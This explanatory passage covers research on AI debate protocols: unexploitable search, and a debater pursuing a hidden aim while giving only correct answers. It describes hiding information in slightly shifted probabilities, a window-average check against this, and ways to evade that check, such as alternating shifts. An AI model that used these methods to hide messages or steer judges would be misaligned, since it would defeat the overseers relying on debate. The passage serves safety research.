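Bob's silence about the back door at least leads to a wrong verdict, but a debater may also be able to pursue a hidden aim while giving only correct answers. No search for winning lies would reveal this.

Pfau and Irving described the general problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Tasks such as writing a program often have many good solutions, and an AI system could consistently choose those that make later misbehaviour easier. In their main example, researchers ask which experiments to run, and the system gives sound advice but never mentions problems they have overlooked. A commenter replied that this is ordinary underperformance, because if people could recognise the problems, advice that mentioned them would score higher. The commenter agreed that the danger remains when the harm is too subtle for people to recognise even after a good explanation.

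Pfau and Irving propose a game that makes Alice's choices harder to exploit. Bob secretly picks a description of suspicious solutions, and Alice produces a solution. Bob wins if her solution fits his description and he can produce a similarly good solution that does not. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random among the good solutions. If every harmful solution has a harmless one of similar quality close to it, at least half of her choices will be harmless.

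The same commenter thought this could make matters worse, since Bob might pick a description of harmless solutions and push a well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones. One author replied that the game could still make it hard for Alice to serve the same hidden aim across many tasks.

In September 2026, Holland and colleagues showed mathematically that a debater can use this freedom in an existing debate protocol. They illustrate this with a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly argues that it is, but selects evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form an opinion the debater wanted them to have.

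The proof concerns the version of doubly-efficient debate with random human judgements, in which Alice can slightly shift the probabilities she states according to a hidden fact. When K = 1, meaning the argument is not very sensitive to small errors, she can shift every probability by almost 1/2,400 with little effect on her chance of winning.

A shift of 1/2,400 is like the bias of a coin that lands heads 50.04% of the time. The information passed on grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the hidden fact is largely revealed. For a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps.

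As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob claim that Alice's probabilities have leaned in one direction over the last W rounds, and the judge then checks the average. This can reveal a steady shift because random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. With K = 1, the check works against shifts of at least 1/(150√W), so the window must be longer than 256 rounds to catch any that Alice could previously make safely. A window of 10,000 rounds catches shifts of 1/15,000. Alice still wins at least 3/5 of the time if her claim is correct and she does not shift her estimates, but she wins at most one time in 150 if she shifts them by at least the detectable amount.

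With a longer window, the judge has to check more rounds. Alice could also make smaller shifts over a longer debate. Or she could shift up in odd rounds and down in even ones, so that the average shift stays near zero and only a reader who knows the pattern can recover the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the steady shifts they studied.
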